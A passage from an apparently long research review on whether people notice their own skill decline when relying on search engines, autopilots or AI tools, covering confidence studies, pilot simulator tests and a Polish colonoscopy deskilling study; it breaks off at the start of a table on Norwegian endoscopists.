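Koriat and Bjork's students knew that the experimenters had supplied the words, but people who look something up may lose track of where the answer came from. In 2015 Matthew Fisher, Mariel Goddu and Frank Keil published nine experiments on this. In the basic design, some participants used the internet to look up explanations, such as how a zip works, and others answered the same questions without it. Everyone then rated how well they could explain things in unrelated areas, such as the weather or American history. Those who had searched rated themselves higher.

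The searchers had also read more, so in one experiment Fisher, Goddu and Keil gave the other group the text that the searchers had to find. The searchers still rated themselves higher, and in later experiments they did so even when their searches found nothing useful. *Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability* (Eliseev and Marsh, 2023) replicated the effect in four experiments that compared people who searched for explanations with people who read the same explanations without searching.

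These experiments relied on self-ratings. Adrian Ward, a marketing researcher at the University of Texas at Austin, also gave people a test. *People attribute information they found online to their own memory* (Sanchez, 2022) describes the eight experiments that he published in 2021. In the first, participants answered ten general-knowledge questions, either alone or with Google. The Google users got more of them right, but they were also more confident in their own memory. In the third experiment, participants took a quiz with or without Google, saw the correct answers, and predicted their score on a second quiz, for which nobody could use Google. Those who had used Google on the first quiz predicted higher scores than the others, but did no better.

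This third experiment is the strongest evidence here on whether people can judge their unaided performance, because Ward asked participants for that judgment and then checked it. Still, the result has two possible explanations. Participants might have mistaken information from Google for their own knowledge, or they might just have felt that the first quiz went well. Ward's fourth experiment gives some support to the second explanation. He told some people who had worked alone that they had got eight out of ten right, and those who believed him became as confident in their memory as the Google users.

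Ward's eighth experiment is better evidence that people really do confuse the internet's knowledge with their own. Participants answered 50 questions from their own knowledge, with Google or with Wikipedia. They then saw the same questions mixed with 20 new ones, and said whether they had answered each from their own knowledge or from the internet. The Google users made more mistakes than the Wikipedia users and more often credited their own memory with answers they had found online. He suggests that having to read through an encyclopaedia article reminds people that the knowledge is someone else's.

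Two of Ward's experiments show what prevents the inflation. In one, participants who had to write down their own answer before consulting Google ended up less confident, and predicted lower scores on a future test, than people who went straight to Google. In the other, people who had to wait 25 seconds for search results were no more confident than those who worked without Google. Ward's explanation is that search is normally so fast that people never find out whether they could have remembered the answer. Hamilton and Qi's *Search Fluency Mistaken for Understanding* reports a related experiment in which easier searches made people more confident in their own knowledge.

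These experiments all measure what people believe about their current knowledge, usually minutes after a quiz. Ward's participants had not lost any knowledge by using Google for ten questions, and he did not track anyone's memory over months of relying on it. Fisher, Smiley and Grillo (2021), in *Information without knowledge*, found that people who studied for a quiz by searching online learned less than people who received the same information directly. But their study measured how much people learned, so it doesn't show what happens to a skill that someone already has.

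### When searching makes no difference

Searching does not always raise people's opinion of themselves. *The Influence of Feeling-of-Knowing on Metacognitive Processes in the Digital Media Environment* (Lew and Flanagin, 2024) reports two studies, with 249 and 268 American participants. Participants first tried to answer trivia questions from memory and rated their feeling of knowing for those they could not answer. Lew and Flanagin then randomly assigned them to look up the answers, receive them without searching, or get no answers. Finally, participants rated their intelligence, memory and skill at finding information.

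Overall, the three groups rated themselves about the same. In the first study, how people got their answers accounted for about 0.3% of the variation in their self-ratings. The one exception was that, among those who searched, people with a stronger feeling of knowing rated themselves as better at finding information.

The second study also asked participants to predict what percentage of questions they would get right on a similar quiz without a search engine. Their predictions again did not depend on whether they had searched. But those who mostly felt that they knew the missing answers predicted 72% on average, compared with 52% for those who mostly felt that they did not. The higher prediction may be reasonable, because people with a strong feeling of knowing may know more, although Lew and Flanagin find it paradoxical that people should think well of their memory just after failing to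 recall an answer. Nobody took the second quiz, so we cannot tell whether 72% was too high.

These results may conflict with Ward's less than they appear to. Everyone in Lew and Flanagin's studies had to try each question and admit they couldn't answer it before searching. This resembles Ward's experiment, where writing down their own answers first lowered people's confidence. If that explains the difference, the effect depends on whether people attempt the problem before they see the answer. Lew and Flanagin's studies were also too small to rule out a weak effect.

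Taking a quiz can also lower people's opinion of themselves. Coane, Cipollini and colleagues (2023), in *The influence of general knowledge test performance on self-ratings*, asked people to rate themselves before and after a quiz. Those who took a hard quiz rated their memory, knowledge and intelligence lower afterwards. So when people who used Google rate themselves above people who struggled through the same questions without it, part of the gap may come from the second group's discouragement. This could explain some of Ward's results, but not those of Eliseev and Marsh, whose comparison group had the explanations to read.

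Some research on search engines and memory has also failed to replicate. In 2011 Betsy Sparrow and colleagues reported, among other findings, that hard trivia questions make people think of computers and search engines. Camerer and colleagues failed to reproduce this in 2018, and so did *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions cause a “Google Stroop effect”*. Sparrow objected that Camerer's team had shown people the same words repeatedly. The finding concerns what people think of when they are stuck, so the failed replications are not direct evidence against Ward or Fisher, but they are a reason to want more independent replications of their work. Lew and Flanagin report one from 2018, in which Hamilton and Yao repeated one of Ward's earlier experiments and found the same inflation, which was larger when people searched on a familiar device.

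### From search engines to AI

Limited evidence suggests that chatbots do not inflate people's confidence in their own abilities the way search engines do, even though chatbots supply answers more readily. In the first of two experiments in *Mind or Machine?*, people who used a search engine rated their own abilities more highly, but people who got information from a conversational digital agent did not. In the second, a more humanlike agent may even have lowered people's opinion of themselves. The suggested explanation is that a conversation makes it clear that the knowledge belongs to someone or something else. This would also fit the result of Maier and colleagues' experiment, in which participants slightly underrated themselves after practising with a chatbot.

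But many AI tools are not conversational. Software that marks mammograms in advance, or completes a line of code as the programmer types, leaves the user no chance to try first. Such tools resemble Ward's ordinary Google search in that respect, so the results for chatbots may not apply to them.

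## How well people forecast the fading of an unpractised skill

The experiments on searching the internet lasted minutes, and nobody loses a skill that quickly. Researchers have tested whether people can tell that a skill is fading by teaching volunteers something new, sending them away for weeks without practice, and comparing the decline they expected with the decline measured by a retest. These volunteers knew they had stopped practising, whereas a radiologist who works with AI still reads scans every day.

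Skills deteriorate without regular practice, although many people believe that you never forget how to ride a bicycle. Annett, Wilson and Piech (1981) call this belief a myth in *Research Report—Skill Loss, Part I*, even though people seldom fall off after a long break. *Procedural skill retention and decay*, a 2025 meta-analysis of 457 reports, estimates that people who stop using a skill lose, on average, half of the accuracy they gained in training after about six and a half months and half of the speed after about 13 months. Someone out of practice may therefore keep up a good pace while making more mistakes, which she would probably find harder to notice than a loss of speed.

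Average rates of skill loss are a poor guide to any particular skill, so a person can know that skills fade and still have little idea how much of hers is left. In *Microsurgical skill decay in novices one year after training*, beginners still had about three quarters of their gain in speed after a year. *Evidence for recency of practice standards for regulated health practitioners in Australia*, a 2023 review, describes orthopaedic trainees who learned a keyhole shoulder technique on a simulator and had lost it completely after six months without using it.

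### Forecasts of one's own decline

The most direct evidence comes from five experiments in a working paper called *(Inaccurate) Beliefs about Skill Decay*, which Dinerstein (2025) summarises in *When AI Takes Over*. In the first three, online participants learned a task, took a break of one, two or three weeks, and then did the task again. Before the retest they guessed how well they would do. They expected some decline, but too little:

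| Task | Share of the actual decline that participants expected |
|---|---|
| Translating Latin | 47% |
| Predicting the output of computer code | 41% |
| Tracing a line with the mouse controls reversed | 72% |

Suppose someone scores 80 in Latin at the end of training and 60 after the break (invented figures). If she is typical, she expects to lose about 9 of those 20 points and forecasts a score of 71. Her forecast is 11 points too high, a bias of +11, even though she knew her Latin would get worse.

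The size of the error did not reliably depend on the length of the break or on people's initial skill. Older participants lost more skill over two weeks and were less aware of it. Dinerstein gives no sample sizes or margins of error, so the differences between the tasks may be less reliable than they appear.

In the fourth experiment, participants made one forecast right after learning the skill and another two weeks later, just before the retest. The second was 42% more accurate, but it still missed 36% of the decline. (If "42% more accurate" means that the error shrank by 42%, the first forecast had missed about 62%.)

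In the fifth experiment, people forecast how much someone else's skill would decline. They were far more accurate than the people who judged themselves, which suggests that self-flattery explains part of the error. But they were also too optimistic, even though they had no reason to flatter a stranger. Both groups also seem to have misunderstood what predicts a score after a break. Average score, best score and age all helped to predict it, but the people who judged themselves relied heavily on their best score and more or less ignored their age. Those who judged others made the same mistake to a lesser degree.

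Forecasts did not get worse as training increased. This contradicts a third explanation, that people who have mastered a task cannot imagine doing it badly.

### Stability bias

Koriat, Bjork and colleagues (2004), in *Predicting One's Own Forgetting*, propose that people can forecast their memory from experience, by noticing how easily the material comes to them now, or from theory, by applying what they believe about memory. How easily it comes to them now does not depend on the date of the test, so someone who forecasts from experience should give the same answer whether the test is in a minute or in a week.

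In their first experiment, 60 students studied 60 pairs of Hebrew words for four seconds each. After each pair, they predicted their recall of it, as Koriat and Bjork's students did, and at the end they estimated how many pairs they would recall in all. A third of the students knew that the test would follow immediately, a third the next day, and a third after a week.

| Time of test | Predicted, pair by pair | Predicted, overall | Actual recall |
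|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 52% | 37% | 53% |
| Next day | 50% | 41% | 29% |
| After a week | 54% | 43% | 18% |

Recall fell by about two thirds over the week, but the students' predictions did not fall. Their pair-by-pair predictions went from almost unbiased for the immediate test to 36 points too high for the test a week later. They could still tell which pairs they were more likely to remember about equally well, with an average gamma of 0.67 for the immediate test and 0.70 for the later one. A professional might likewise know which parts of her job she is weakest at without realising that she has got worse at all of them.

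The students knew that memory fades. When Koriat and colleagues asked people to estimate their recall after several delays, the estimates closely matched the real decline. Asking people how much they would forget, instead of how much they would remember, also improved the estimates. Apparently people use what they know about forgetting only when the question reminds them of it.

Psychologists call this tendency to treat one's memory as fixed *stability bias*. It affects predictions of learning as well as forgetting. People who know they will study a list several times predict little or no benefit from the extra study, although they improve a great deal. Self-flattery cannot explain this error, because people are underrating their future scores.

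### Confidence after resuscitation training

Cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) is a useful professional example, because staff learn it on a known date, may go months without using it, and can take a test on a manikin. *Impact of structured basic life-support course on nurses' cardiopulmonary resuscitation knowledge* reports results for 57 nurses in a children's department in a low-resource country:

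| | Before training | Right after | Six months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good CPR when working alone | 0% | 63% | 16% |
| Good chest compressions with a second rescuer | 28% | 86% | 63% |
| Good breaths with a bag and mask | 25% | 93% | 97% |
| Average score on a knowledge test | 58% | 83% | 76% |

The nurses remembered most of what they had learned about CPR, but few could still perform it well alone. A nurse who judges her competence by whether she remembers the steps could easily overestimate it.

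A nurse could not safely use these figures to predict how well she would keep her own skills, because results for the same skill differ between studies. The health workers in the table kept their skill with the bag and mask, but in *eHBB*, a trial of refresher training in newborn resuscitation, pass rates for that skill were 23 to 31 percentage points lower after three months. Pass rates had partly recovered by six months, possibly because the repeated tests served as practice.

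Confidence also falls after training, but perhaps not by as much. *Simulation Improves Internal Medicine Resident Confidence With Defibrillation, Cardioversion, and Transcutaneous Pacemaker* followed hospital doctors in training who practised giving electric shocks to the heart and pacing it through the skin. Their average confidence score rose from 16.7 to 23.5 after the session, then fell to 21.2 at six months and 21.0 at eleven, so they kept nearly two thirds of the gain. Traffic police in *Impact of a postcrash first aid educational program on knowledge* rated their confidence in first aid at about 2 out of 5 before a course, 4.15 immediately after it and 3.78 six months later.

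Comparing these figures with the nurses' 16% gives only weak evidence that confidence outlasts skill, because the groups learned different things and the doctors and police who answered the later surveys may have been the ones who still felt competent. Only 21 doctors answered at eleven months, compared with 33 right after the session, and several had used the skills on patients in the meantime. Some trainees do feel less sure over time. In *Basic Life-Support Learning in Undergraduate Students of Sports Sciences*, confidence had dropped below 70% eight months after training.

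A convincing study would measure the same people's confidence and skill at each point in time. *Comparison of Long-Term Effects between Chest Compression-Only CPR Training and Conventional CPR* comes close. Most of the police officers in that study were highly confident right after training, when they performed well, and their tested skills had declined three months later. Showing whether they noticed the decline would also require a measure of their confidence at three months.

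People can also be overconfident from the start. *Medical and Physician Assistant Student Competence in Basic Life Support* found that students performed several parts of CPR poorly immediately after training, yet the vast majority said they were confident in their skills.

### Physicians' judgments of their own competence

The best-known review of how well doctors judge themselves, published by Davis and colleagues in *JAMA* in 2006, gathered 17 studies that compared physicians' self-assessments with external measures, such as tests or observed performance. *Enhancing nursing and other healthcare professionals' knowledge of childhood sexual abuse* notes that the review found positive associations in seven areas. The other 13 of its 20 comparisons showed little or no relationship, or an inverse one.

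These discouraging results show whether the doctors who rate themselves highly also score highly, not whether doctors notice that they are getting worse. Suppose ten surgeons rank themselves in the right order, and over five years each loses ten points of skill without changing her self-rating. The association between self-rating and skill would still be perfect, even though none of them had noticed her decline. Conversely, a surgeon who has no idea how she compares with her colleagues may still know that she was better five years ago.

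Later work has mostly accepted the pessimistic conclusion and looked for remedies. *Self-assessment of residents in respect of attitudes to communication* still describes physicians' ability to assess themselves as limited. *Video-based interventions to improve self-assessment accuracy among physicians*, a 2023 review, examined whether doctors judge themselves better after watching recordings of themselves or of an expert. The studies' outcomes varied too much for the reviewers to combine them in a meta-analysis. Davis and colleagues had recommended two outside sources of information, objective benchmarks and, for communication skills, feedback from several people who work with the doctor.

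Knowing how one's skill ranks may not be enough to predict one's performance accurately. In *Unskilled and optimistic*, Simons (2013) found that people who knew their relative skill still predicted better results than they got.

### What makes the forecasts more accurate

People forecast more accurately after a delay, as the second forecast in Dinerstein's fourth experiment shows. But with Nelson and Dunlosky's word pairs, the delay helped only when people had to try to recall the answer, so trying to recall it seems to matter more than waiting.

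*Optimal Memory Retention with Learning from Forgetting* (Görgülü, 2025) presents an economic model in which each success or failure at recalling something gives a person evidence of how fast she forgets, and she adjusts her effort accordingly. Görgülü also tested the model in a laboratory experiment. According to Baggott (2025), who describes the research for the University of Toronto, people retain some knowledge of what they are likely to forget.

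The benefit of a bad result can be temporary, though. In *Confidence biases and learning among intuitive Bayesians* (2017), participants whose performance was declining lowered their forecasts when asked again after four rounds. They then worked harder, did better and became more confident again. The least able ended up about as confident as they had been at the start. Some of this renewed confidence was reasonable, because their performance had improved, but the researchers concluded that they held on to their original beliefs more firmly than the evidence justified.

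In six experiments with 2,225 participants, Kardas (2018) found that watching others perform a skill made people more confident that they could do it themselves, but no better at it. A person who spends her day watching an AI do work she used to do might stay confident in the same way. This is a guess, because the experiments tested gaining a skill, not keeping one.

### Skills practised for years

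The participants in the laboratory experiments had only recently learned the Latin or word pairs that they forgot. Most studies of skill decay in health care also test novices or recent graduates, according to the Australian review. People generally retain a skill better the more thoroughly they have mastered it, so someone who has read scans for twenty years should lose her skill more slowly.

It is hard to say whether an expert would also forecast the loss better. She may have experienced it before. A violinist who has returned from several long breaks remembers how she sounded each time, and Annett and colleagues observe that highly skilled musicians and sportsmen readily agree that they need to keep practising. But an expert also has many years of performances from which to remember the best, and Dinerstein's participants went wrong partly by relying on their own best performances. An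 expert who has never stopped working also has no earlier break to learn from.

Long practice does not guarantee that a skill will survive. Sungwoo Cho's *The Effect of Robot Assistance on Skills* (2024), a study of professional umpires, found that their accuracy fell below its earlier level after they lost the robot's help, according to the abstract in National Affairs. The result does not show whether the umpires had expected the decline.

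## Airline pilots and the autopilot

Airline pilots still work in their field every week, unlike the volunteers who forgot their Latin, but automation does much of the flying. Researchers have tested many of them in simulators with some or all of the automation switched off.

### The ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes the underlying problem, mainly in industrial plants but with some examples from cockpits. Engineers who consider human operators unreliable automate everything they can and leave the rest to the operator. The operator then has to watch the system and take over when it fails, which calls for more skill than normal operation does. But after years of watching, a formerly experienced operator may have become inexperienced.

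The most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training because they give operators the least practice. Bainbridge added that the first people to supervise automated plants relied on skills they had gained by running them by hand, and that their successors would lack those skills.

An operator who takes over from the automation may not realize that she is out of practice. If she adjusts the controls and the process starts to swing back and forth, she will struggle to tell whether the plant is faulty or she has misjudged the adjustment. Automation can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the fault is beyond control, much as the AI hides the radiologist's decline.

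Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short period in every shift or, failing that, giving them practice on a simulator.

### Sixteen pilots in a simulator

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested which skills pilots keep after years of automated flying. They recruited 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots (seven captains and nine first officers) from American airlines, who had flown nearly 18,000 hours on average. The pilots had spent about three quarters of those hours in aircraft with a flight management computer, which stores the route and tracks the aircraft's progress along it.

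Each pilot spent about five hours in a 747-400 simulator of the most realistic grade at a NASA research centre. They flew into Memphis, an airport most of them did not know. A second pilot, working with the researchers, carried out routine tasks on request but gave no advice and pointed out no problems.

Casner and colleagues took away different parts of the automation to test different skills:

- **Hand control.** The pilots flew with the autopilot, then by hand with a flight director (a display that shows which way to steer), and then by hand with only the basic instruments.
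- **Navigation.** They found their way without the flight management computer, using radio beacons on the ground.
- **Diagnosis.** They dealt with three instrument faults. The researchers had secretly disabled the warnings that normally announce such faults.

The researchers counted only errors big enough to matter in real operations, such as straying more than 10 knots from an assigned speed, 300 feet from an assigned altitude or three nautical miles from a point on the route.

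The pilots' hand-flying skills were a little rusty but mostly sound, even though only two of the 16 said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off. While approaching the airport area on basic instruments, they missed 1 of 48 course assignments, 7 of 48 speeds and 5 of 48 altitudes. With the autopilot, they missed no courses, 4 speeds and 1 altitude, and the difference was not statistically significant. They did worst at holding their speed after breaking off a landing, when a lot happens at once. In one of the two hand-flown conditions, they missed 12 of 32 speed assignments at that stage.

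Navigation went much worse:

| Task without the flight management computer | Pilots who made a significant error (out of 16) |
|---|---|
| Tuning in a radio beacon | 1 |
| Flying to the beacon | 1 |
| Setting the course for the final approach | 4 |
| Staying above the minimum altitude | 3 |
| Identifying the point at which to break off the landing | 7 |
| Flying the correct heading afterwards | 6 |

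Only one of the 16 pilots completed the exercise without a significant navigation error. Fifteen tuned in the beacon, so they still knew how to work the equipment. The pilots made their errors when they had to consult the chart, work out where they were and decide what came next. Four read an altitude aloud from the chart and then failed to descend to it. None of the 16 said they practised this kind of navigation.

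When the instruments failed, the pilots nearly always noticed something was wrong, but many did not follow it up. In the first fault, the pilot's altimeter lagged behind the true altitude. The five pilots who never checked the other altimeters all strayed from their assigned altitude. The third fault made every airspeed reading in the cockpit wrong, and 15 pilots followed the false readings until the stall warning went off. Half of the group set off no more than two warnings before resolving the problem, and the other half set off between four and 13. Pilots who had practised puzzling instrument readings in their airline's training did no better than the rest.

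### Why hand control held up better

The results match an experiment that Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer published in 1971. They trained pilots to fly on instruments and tested them again after four months without flying. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls, but had lost much of their ability to remember procedures, keep track of which steps remained and picture where the aircraft was. Hand control probably lasts longer because pilots have practised it until it is automatic. Building and updating a mental picture of the flight, by contrast, is "flat-out intellectual work", as Casner told Inside Science.

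In principle, pilots can practise the mental work while the computer navigates, by following along and checking each step. Casner and colleagues checked whether they did by asking them, roughly every two minutes, what they were thinking about. They were thinking about something other than the flight 20% of the time when the computer was navigating and 5% of the time when it was off. Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). Perhaps they had fallen out of the habit of following the flight, and their skills had faded as a result. But the study tested 16 pilots once, so it is equally possible that some people are less attentive with or without automation.

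Other studies suggest that manual control fades too. In Ebbatson's *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners* (2009), an examiner judged that a significant proportion of the airline pilots flew poorly by hand. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), Haslbeck and Hörmann had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly an approach by hand on basic instruments, and concluded that automation erodes fine control. These results are compatible with Casner's, because a pilot can lose precision well before she strays 300 feet from her altitude.

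Both studies also found that recent hand-flying predicted performance better than long-term experience did. A captain with 18,000 hours may therefore overrate herself if she judges her skill by the length of her career.

### What pilots believe about their own skills

Pilots have worried about losing their skills since highly automated airliners arrived. Ebbatson describes a 1985 survey by Curry of pilots who had recently moved to the Boeing 767. More than 80% strongly agreed that the new technology could erode manual flying skill, but only 63% thought that their own had suffered. The AMA's survey of physicians found a similar gap. Curry's pilots may have underestimated their own loss of skill, or they may have judged it correctly, since 87% said that they flew by hand as much as possible. In an Australian government survey from 1998, 43% of pilots said that their manual skills had declined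 since they began flying advanced aircraft.

Few studies compare how well pilots think they fly with how well they actually fly. Casner and colleagues asked their pilots how often they practised, but not how well they expected to fly. Ebbatson, like Haslbeck and Hörmann, mainly studied how practice affects performance.

Michael Gillen, an airline captain, described the most direct comparison for airline pilots in *Diminishing Skills?* (AeroSafety World, 2010). Thirty pilots from American airlines answered a questionnaire and flew five manoeuvres in a simulator on basic instruments. A check pilot graded each manoeuvre from 1 to 5, where 4 was the standard for an airline pilot's licence and 3 meant minor deviations that the pilot promptly corrected. Average grades ranged from 2.4 for holding (circling in a fixed pattern while waiting to land) to 3.2 for take-off.

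All 30 pilots had agreed, 53% of them strongly, that they could fly four of these manoeuvres on basic instruments alone. Their average grades for those four were between 3.0 and 3.2, so Gillen concluded that the pilots had a false sense of confidence. But 79% also agreed, at least somewhat, that their basic instrument skills had declined over time. Most apparently knew they had got worse but still overestimated what they could do.

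The study is weak evidence for either half of that conclusion. A pilot who says she could fly a manoeuvre may expect to wobble and correct herself, so a grade of 3 instead of 4 does not show that she misjudged her ability. Nobody had graded the same pilots years earlier, so we cannot tell whether they judged the size of their decline correctly. The questionnaire answers did not correlate with the grades, but nearly everyone gave similar answers, which would have made a correlation hard to find.

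Childs, Spears and Prophet's *Private Pilot Flight Skill Retention 8, 16, and 24 Months Following Certification* (1983) had a better design for this question, although it covered new private pilots in light aircraft. The participants worked for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and most flew little after qualifying. Their error rate rose from about 9% at their licence test to 42% two years later. At the eight-month check, their ratings of their overall proficiency correlated moderately with their actual performance, at 0.50 before the flight and 0.69 after it. For individual manoeuvres the average correlation was only 0.36, so a pilot might know roughly how rusty she was without knowing whether to practise landings or stalls. As with the physicians in the review by Davis and colleagues, these correlations do not show whether the pilots as a group rated themselves too highly.

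*Cognitive Skill Degradation* (Lubold, Finseth and colleagues, 2024), a more recent study for the FAA, tested 24 pilots qualified on the Airbus A320 or Boeing 737. Eight were flying regularly, eight had been away for six to 12 months, and eight for one to two years. Some pilots described doing things in the simulator that they had not done. One who had been away for more than a year noticed the problem during the session and said he or she "had the comfort and confidence but not the performance".

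The three groups of pilots reported similar workloads, but those who had been away longest made 64% less small talk than those who were flying regularly. Lubold and colleagues suggest that the pilots who talked less may have been mildly overloaded or conscious of flying badly. If so, a colleague in the next seat might notice signs of strain that don't show up in a questionnaire.

Half of the 24 pilots also had trouble programming a holding pattern into the computer, and those who flew regularly had as much trouble as the rest. Some gaps in skill therefore have causes other than time away from flying. The pilots may never have learned the procedure well, or may rarely have needed it at work.

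### How aviation responded

Aviation authorities do not rely on airline pilots to report that they are rusty. In the United States, an airline pilot who has not made three take-offs and landings in the past 90 days must requalify before carrying passengers. Airline pilots must also pass regular proficiency checks, usually in a simulator. In Britain, when Ebbatson was writing, airline pilots took an operator's check twice a year and a licence check once a year.

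These rules ensure that pilots fly and are observed flying, but not that they fly much by hand. A pilot can make three take-offs and landings while the automation handles everything in between. According to Ebbatson, the British checks required only a small set of manual tasks. The CAA, the British regulator, had warned in *Flight Crew Reliance on Automation* (2004) that crews who depended on automation might lack the skills to respond when it failed.

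In January 2013, the FAA issued a safety alert encouraging airlines to have pilots fly by hand when conditions allow. It had found an increase in manual handling errors, and warned that constant use of automation could leave pilots less able to recover an aircraft quickly. In 2022, it published broader guidance on flight path management, which again recommends regular manual flying and covers how crews should monitor the automation. Both documents are advisory.

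Encouraging pilots to fly by hand may not be enough to maintain their skills. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis*, a trade-press report from December 2025, describes fading manual skills even among experienced instructors. It attributes the decline to restrictive airline policies, too much reliance on simulators and pilots' fear of the software that airlines use to flag unusual flying. Ebbatson made a similar point about this software in 2009. Pilots who practise by hand on an ordinary flight risk having to explain a clumsy approach, so the software can discourage the practice that would prevent poor flying.

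Private pilots are not checked frequently, and Childs and colleagues pointed out that the American system left them largely responsible for deciding what further training they needed. Yet the pilots in their study could not reliably tell which manoeuvring skills they had lost.

Testing has an obvious advantage over self-report, and other professions that use AI could adopt it, but a test detects only losses in the skills it measures. Nearly all the pilots in Casner's study would have done well on a test of tuning in radio beacons, but most would have failed one that also required them to keep track of their position. A pilot can also prepare for a scheduled check, so the result may overstate her everyday ability.

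### An autopilot and an AI that gives advice

An autopilot in the narrow sense holds the heading, altitude or speed that the pilot has selected. The pilot knows whether it is on, so she can count how often she has flown by hand in the past month, which is a reasonable guide to her skill. A radiologist who reads scans already marked by an AI has no comparable count, because she and the AI both contribute to every reading.

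The flight management computer and the automatic fault warnings are more like an AI assistant because they take over mental work. Casner's pilots had the most trouble when they had to do that work themselves. But even these systems mostly track a plan the crew has approved or report that a particular part has failed. An AI that suggests a diagnosis also takes over some of the judgment. Bainbridge noted in 1983 that an operator who follows a computer's advice gets no practice in thinking for herself.

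An autopilot's failures are also easier to recognise than an AI assistant's. An autopilot usually disconnects with an alarm when it reaches its limits, and the pilot has to take over. An AI assistant may keep giving fluent answers to questions it cannot handle. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* adds that text or code from an AI often has no single correct version to check it against. A pilot who drifts 300 feet off her altitude can normally see the error on the altimeter straight away, but a doctor who accepts a wrong diagnosis may not find out for months.

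## Colonoscopy with automated polyp detection

The best medical evidence on skill after exposure to AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor called an endoscopist passes a flexible camera through the patient's large bowel to look for growths called polyps. Some polyps are adenomas, which can turn into cancer, so she removes them during the examination. Detection software analyses the video as she works and draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp. She still steers the camera and decides what to remove, but she may get less practice at searching.

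### The adenoma detection rate

An endoscopist's *adenoma detection rate* is the share of her colonoscopies in which she finds at least one adenoma. If she examines 200 patients and finds adenomas in 50 of them, her rate is 25%, no matter how many she finds in each of the 50.

The rate matters because it predicts cancer. According to *Challenges Facing the Detection of Colonic Polyps*, patients whose endoscopist had a rate below 20% were ten times as likely to develop cancer after the examination as those whose endoscopist had a higher rate.

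An endoscopist's adenoma detection rate also depends on who her patients are. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), doctors in Poland found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and 14.8% of younger patients. An endoscopist's rate can therefore fall because her patients are younger than last year's.

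In randomised trials, AI usually raises the adenoma detection rate. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, cites a pooled analysis of 44 trials in which the rate was 44.7% with AI and 36.7% without. Results in everyday practice are less consistent. A three-month trial of one system at Zhou's hospital found no significant difference, and the unit stopped using it.

### Nineteen doctors in Poland

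Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that began using detection software in late 2021 as part of a larger trial. The software switched on or off automatically according to the date, so the same doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others. The researchers later compared colonoscopies from roughly the three months before the centres introduced the software with those done on AI-free days in the three months after. They excluded the first 100 procedures at each centre after the introduction, to give doctors time to get used to the system.

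The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had practised for nearly 28 years on average. Before they had the software, they found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4%. Afterwards, on days without it, they found them in 145 of 648, or 22.4%. The fall of 6 percentage points was statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5 points. Most of the doctors' rates fell, but four rose.

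The doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients on days when the software was on and 22.4% on days when it was off, but even with the software they did no better than before they had any AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some randomised trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI because exposure to it had already made the doctors worse at the unaided colonoscopies used for comparison.

These figures also complicate the argument that good assisted results hide a loss of skill. The software did not fully offset the decline. If the centres had tracked all their colonoscopies together, they would have seen the rate fall from 28.4% to 24.0%.

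### Objections to the Polish study

The main objection is that the two periods had different patients. Those in the second period were slightly younger, which should lower the detection rate, and more of them were men, which should raise it. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, and the decline remained. But Poland also suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study. This freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of procedures in the study, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have differed in ways the records do not show, and the records of more than a third of all patients lack a reason for the examination. Zhou thinks some of these differences probably still affect the result.

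If the later patients had fewer adenomas, that would also explain why the detection rate with AI was lower than the earlier rate without it. In that case, the doctors might have lost no skill, and the software might have helped them a little.

A second objection is that the study has no data on *withdrawal time*, the time the doctor spends inspecting the bowel as she pulls the camera back out. Doctors who were suddenly doing more procedures may have hurried, and a hurried doctor finds fewer adenomas even if her skill is intact.

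The study's other outcomes did not decline significantly, but this is weaker evidence against a real loss of skill than *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) suggests when it describes the two as hard to reconcile. The average number of adenomas per colonoscopy fell from 0.54 to 0.43, which just missed statistical significance but was a drop of about a fifth, as was the fall in the detection rate. The number of advanced adenomas, which are more likely to become cancer, did not change, but they were so rare that the study could not have ruled out a fall of nearly half. Large growths are also easier to see, so a doctor who had become less careful in searching might still find them.

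Budzyń and colleagues acknowledged most of these problems. They argued that such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much in a few months for other reasons. They also noted that the centres that started with the highest rates had the largest falls, which may be partly *regression to the mean*, in which a centre with an unusually good quarter tends to have a more ordinary one next.

The journal published several letters about the study in December 2025. In one, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggested that doctors who can rely on AI to spot polyps may shift their attention to other parts of the job, such as making sure they have inspected the whole bowel. They considered this harmless as long as hospitals preserve the skills that doctors need when the AI is off or wrong. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori did not return to the patient mix or withdrawal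 times. They described the study as hypothesis-generating and called for trials to test whether the effect is real.

Even if the decline was real, it may have been a change of habit rather than a loss of ability. In an eye-tracking experiment by Troya and colleagues, people's eyes travelled a shorter distance over the screen when they watched colonoscopy videos with AI. A doctor used to waiting for the AI to mark possible polyps may search less without it, although she could still search as well as before if she tried.

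### Thirteen doctors in Norway

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors before they used AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. Six had performed more than 1,000 colonoscopies and seven between 100 and 1,000. Together they performed 5,013 colonoscopies for the study from 2021 to 2025. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study.

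The researchers measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, rather than the share in which the doctor found an adenoma. Norway's national endoscopy register, Gastronet, uses the polyp measure because it does not require a laboratory to examine the tissue.

| | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
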